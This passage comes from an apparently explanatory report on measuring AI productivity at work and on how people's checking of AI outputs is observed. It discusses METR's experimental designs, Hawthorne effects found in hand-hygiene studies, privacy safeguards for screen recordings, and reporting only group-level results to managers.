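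To measure time saved, the company still needs some work done without AI. METR has suggested running shorter and possibly better-paid experiments, using fixed tasks, or assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. It expects the last option to deter more of the keenest AI users and to be less able to detect an effect. The company should also report how many people refuse and how many assigned tasks are left unfinished. One developer in METR's second trial completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

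### Observation and privacy

People may check more carefully when they know someone is recording them. Hospitals have studied how being watched affects handwashing. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that human observers in a Brazilian intensive care unit saw staff clean their hands on 56% to 65% of the occasions when they should have. The figure was 40% when only sensors were recording. The sensors ran day and night, so being watched may not explain the whole difference. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites other studies with effects ranging from seven percentage points to a threefold difference.

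*Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* recommends limiting observation periods, giving people time to get used to observers, or comparing open with secret observation. Secretly recording employees' screens would be hard to justify, but the company can make a similar comparison using the logs it already has for everyone. If people take 20% longer to approve outputs during the recorded week than in the weeks before and after, the recordings probably overstate normal checking. Background logging seems less intrusive, since about half of the students in Hart and colleagues' study forgot it was running.

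Recordings can also reveal private messages and confidential work. Harms and colleagues let participants look through their camera images alone first and delete any they didn't want a researcher to see. A company can do the same with screen recordings, but it should record the length of each deleted section so that researchers can see how much time is missing. Better still, software on the employee's computer could send researchers only the number of minutes spent in each category.

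Managers should see only group results. If individual checking times could affect pay or appraisals, people would have a reason to leave documents open without reading them.
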